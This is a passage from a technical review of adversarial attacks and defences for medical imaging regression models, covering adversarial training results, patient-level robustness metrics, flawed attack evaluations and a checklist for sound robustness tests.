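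With one set of layers, adversarial training clearly reduced the AUC on knee MRI and lung CT, where the team had only a few thousand images. With two sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from ordinary training on either of these or on a dataset of 191,027 chest X-rays. However, the main X-ray test used only 202 images, and the team required a p-value below 0.001 for significance, so the test could have missed a moderate loss. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the adversarially trained model nearly matched the ordinary one but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart and two lung conditions.

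The hospital has to choose a set of normalisation layers before it knows whether anyone has altered the image. Han and colleagues got the high accuracy on clean images with the layers for clean images, and attributed the robustness to the layers for attacked images. They did not show that either set provides both. Normalisation does not depend on classes, so a developer could add it to a regression model unchanged, but no medical regression trial seems to have tried it.

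### Turning years and millimetres into patients

Accuracy counts correctly classified images, while regression error measures distance from the correct value, so the two are hard to compare even as percentages. Adversarial training removed 88% of the contour error that an attack had added to the disc network, but restored only 59% of the accuracy lost on retinal photographs. This doesn't mean that regression models are easier to defend, because a few very inaccurate outlines can dominate an average error, whereas a misclassified image counts once, however wrong the model was. The unitless ratio of attacked to clean error isn't a fair comparison either, because it makes inaccurate models look more robust, as the heart measurements showed.

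Outlines are a rare case where regression and classification can be compared on the same measure, because both kinds of output can be scored by their overlap with the experts' outline. Dong and colleagues tested a U-Net that labels lung pixels on X-rays. Adversarial training raised its overlap under attack from 0.25 to 0.86 and lowered its clean overlap from 0.988 to 0.981. For the disc network's predicted contour, it raised overlap under attack from 0.14 to 0.83 and lowered clean overlap from 0.93 to 0.92. The organs and attack budgets differ, but both networks show nearly the same pattern of a large gain under attack and a small loss on clean images.

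For other outputs, researchers can count patients. One way is to choose a clinical tolerance $\tau$ and report the share of patients whose prediction an attack can move further than that:

$$\text{share moved} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)|>\tau\right].$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The equivalent for classifiers is the fooling ratio, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes. Replacing $f(x_i)$ with the true value $y_i$ gives the counterpart of a classifier's error rate under attack, which is one minus its attacked accuracy.

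The choice of tolerance can change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose an attack shifts every prediction of one bone age model by 6 months. It shifts 10% of another model's predictions by 5 years and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is 6 months for both models. With a tolerance of 1 year, the first model fails for no children and the second for 10%. With a tolerance of 4 months, the first fails for all children and the second still for 10%. Researchers should therefore report the share of failures at several tolerances.

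A published average error of $m$ shows only that the share of errors above $\tau$ is at most $m/\tau$. Ma and Liang's best fixed-budget landmark model had an average error of 2.46 mm under their strongest attack, so up to 62% of landmarks could have been more than 4 mm off. The true share is probably far lower, but calculating it would require the individual errors.

The other way is to count patients who cross a treatment threshold. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and doctors use 40% as one cut-off when choosing treatment for heart failure. If permitted perturbations can move a model's prediction by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, an attacker can change the decision for anyone whose prediction on the unaltered image is between 37% and 43%.

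The share of patients whose predictions lie within the attack's worst shift of the 40% cutoff depends on the patient population. If the predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the share is 7.9%. In a heart failure clinic where the mean is 40%, it is 23.6%. A classifier that uses this cutoff would therefore look three times as fragile in the clinic, even though the model and the attack are the same. If a defence reduced the worst shift to 1 point, the shares would fall to 2.6% and 8.0%.

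Which patients an attacker would target also depends on the motive. Someone who wants more patients to qualify for a treatment given below 40% only needs to alter predictions between 40% and 43%, which account for 4.8% of patients in the first group. If a certificate limits a patient's prediction to between 41% and 46%, no permitted perturbation can move it below 40%.

### How much of the classification record applies

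The best-supported finding is that the training procedure helps. The gains on disc outlines and skull landmarks are too large to be due to chance, and the CT and image-reconstruction trials had results in the same direction. The evidence for how much error remains is much weaker, because no one has attacked these models with anything as thorough as AutoAttack. None of the trials tested the prediction of a single clinical number, such as bone age.

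Both regression models and classifiers can lose accuracy on clean images when they are made robust, and the size of the loss varies widely. In the regression trials, it ranged from no significant loss on CT images of a plastic test object to a doubled error in MRI reconstruction. Among classifiers, the tissue model's error rate doubled, while some X-ray models lost no accuracy. Despite better methods, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust classifiers of everyday photographs are still substantially less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers of the same design. For regression, it is fairly clear that accuracy often falls, but nobody has shown whether the loss mainly affects patients with unusual measurements.

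The claim that random noise gives no protection has less evidence behind it. In medical regression, only the disc study tested it directly. The classification evidence is indirect. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested changes in contrast and mixtures of simple alterations. Han and colleagues did train chest X-ray models on random noise, but compared them only by asking a radiologist to score how well maps of the influential pixels matched the disease. The models scored 1.35 out of 5 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. The theory for a model with one output supports the claim, but networks that remove noise from images are an exception.

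The mathematics of certified robustness transfers fully from classification to regression once the median prediction replaces the majority vote, and the proof is as strong for ages as for classes. There is little practical evidence for either. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, a medical classifier that combines smoothing with a denoiser and gives the doctor a confidence score. No test of a certified method on a clinical measurement has been found.

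The 2021 cancer study gives some support to treating a wide interval as a warning. Removing the 20% of test images whose predicted class was easiest to change raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. However, the link between sensitivity and error may be weaker in regression. Images near a class boundary are both easy to push into another class and likely to be misclassified, and a regression model has no such boundary.

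### Tests that flatter the defence

In 2023, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*. Each paper used a single X-ray dataset, nine tested only two-class models, and only two tried a strong defence. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small budgets.

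Ghamizi and colleagues ran PGD for 25 steps, and accuracy on the top-ranked disease rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as they enlarged the perturbation budget. True worst-case accuracy can't rise, because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation, so PGD must have missed some damaging perturbations. When they steered one model's predictions towards diseases that rarely accompany the one it had ranked first, accuracy fell from 13.78% to 2.69%. A regression test that only maximizes the squared error can also miss damaging perturbations.

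Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. On the four-class version of the retinal task, the HAT model kept 11.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 6.3%. An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. When it does, the gradients are probably inaccurate guides for the attack, a problem known as gradient masking. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is usually smaller than it was here, but it rarely disappears. For robust ImageNet classifiers listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

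Hidden gradients can also affect robustness tests of regression models. They can arise from the squared error, whose gradient is zero when a prediction is exact, from the vote on a landmark's position and possibly from the heart model's LSTM. A model can also overfit to the attack used in training, a risk that *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes for classifiers. The MRI-to-CT networks face this risk because their developers trained and tested them with the same one-step attack.

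Some perturbation budgets are too small to be meaningful. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained their mammogram models with a budget of 0.15. If that is an L2 norm on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as the size suggests, it averages 0.04 of an 8-bit grey level per pixel on a 1,024 × 1,024 image. That is less than one step in a 12-bit file, so saving the image could erase much of the perturbation. Their ordinary model stayed above 50% accuracy up to a budget of about 5. They attribute this to the high resolution, but their 20-step attack may have been too weak.

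Small test sets make these results less certain. An accuracy near 50% on 240 retinal photographs has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The disc trial tested 20 patients, and the MRI-to-CT trial tested seven. Counting images instead of patients makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because five discs from one spine or many ultrasound frames from one video are not independent.

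### What a sound regression test needs

AutoAttack can't run on an age model without changes. One of its losses compares the score of the correct class with those of the other classes and requires at least three classes. Another part searches for the nearest class boundary. AutoAttack also saves a lot of time by stopping its attack on an image as soon as the predicted class changes, but a regression attack has no equivalent stopping point.

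Most of the attacks used on classifiers can be adapted to regression. PGD with automatic step sizes and gradient-free search both work on any numerical output. The boundary search works once the tester sets a tolerance and treats the edge of the tolerated range as the boundary. The tester then has to run every attack on every image twice, once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and keep the largest error for each patient.

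The attack must also include every step that produces the final predicted value, including any denoising, voting or averaging over noisy copies. If the defence uses random noise, each attack step should average the gradient over fresh noise samples, because a perturbation tailored to one sample may fail on the next. If a method has separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial inputs, the clean and attacked tests should use the same set.

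Two checks can expose a broken attack. The error under attack should never fall as the perturbation budget grows, and with an unlimited budget the attack should be able to push the prediction to almost any value the model can produce. Evaluators should keep adding steps and restarts until the largest error found stops growing.

A report on such a test would then give:

- the budget, with its norm and brightness scale, and whether the perturbation survives saving in the scanner's file format;
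- the clean error, the attacked error against the true value, and the largest shift from the clean prediction in each direction;
- the share of patients beyond several tolerances and across any treatment threshold, with the distribution of clean predictions;
- separate results for patients with unusually high or low true values;
- margins of error calculated by resampling patients, and results from a second hospital;
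- the same figures for ordinary training, for training with random noise, and for a model that always predicts the average.

Gradient attacks on the 200 test X-rays of the RSNA bone age challenge take a modest amount of computation. Ten restarts of 100 steps in each direction require 2,000 gradient computations per X-ray, or 400,000 in total. If each takes 0.02 seconds, the attacks on one model finish in a little over two hours.
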